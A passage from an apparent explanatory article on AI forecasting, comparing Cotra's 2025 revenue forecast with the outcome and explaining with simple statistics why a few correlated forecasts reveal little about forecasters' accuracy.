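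AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast in 2025, even though benchmark scores fell short. Cotra forecast that leading AI companies would have about $17 billion in annualized revenue at the end of the year (December's revenue times twelve), and the reported figure was $30.5 billion. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual warning that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate real-world use. However, the 2024 baseline may have been too low, in which case her forecast was only somewhat pessimistic.

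### How little a few correlated outcomes can establish

METR's staff, Manifold's traders and Cotra all started from the same chart within about three months of each other and arrived at similar numbers, so their forecasts are far from independent tests. If time horizons end the year above 20 hours, that should count as closer to one successful forecast than three. Outcomes are also linked because a single strong model can reach milestones in several fields at once.

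Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of outcomes. If the errors of n forecasts all correlate with each other at ρ, their average error is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. For ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts about AI, but a value that high is plausible when they depend on the same few models.

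Even if the outcomes were independent, we could learn little about the forecasts' accuracy from so few of them. If Cotra's 80% was right for each of her five easier tasks, AI would achieve all five only about a third of the time. Four successes out of five would be only 1.6 times as likely if the true probability for each task were 80% than if it were 60%.

Forecasts of unlikely milestones are even harder to learn from. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could lose all its technical staff and keep at least three quarters of its rate of progress. METR's November study found AI mostly assisting researchers at Anthropic, so the milestone will almost certainly not be reached. But that result would barely help us judge whether 10% was a better forecast than 1%, because it was likely under both (90% and 99%).
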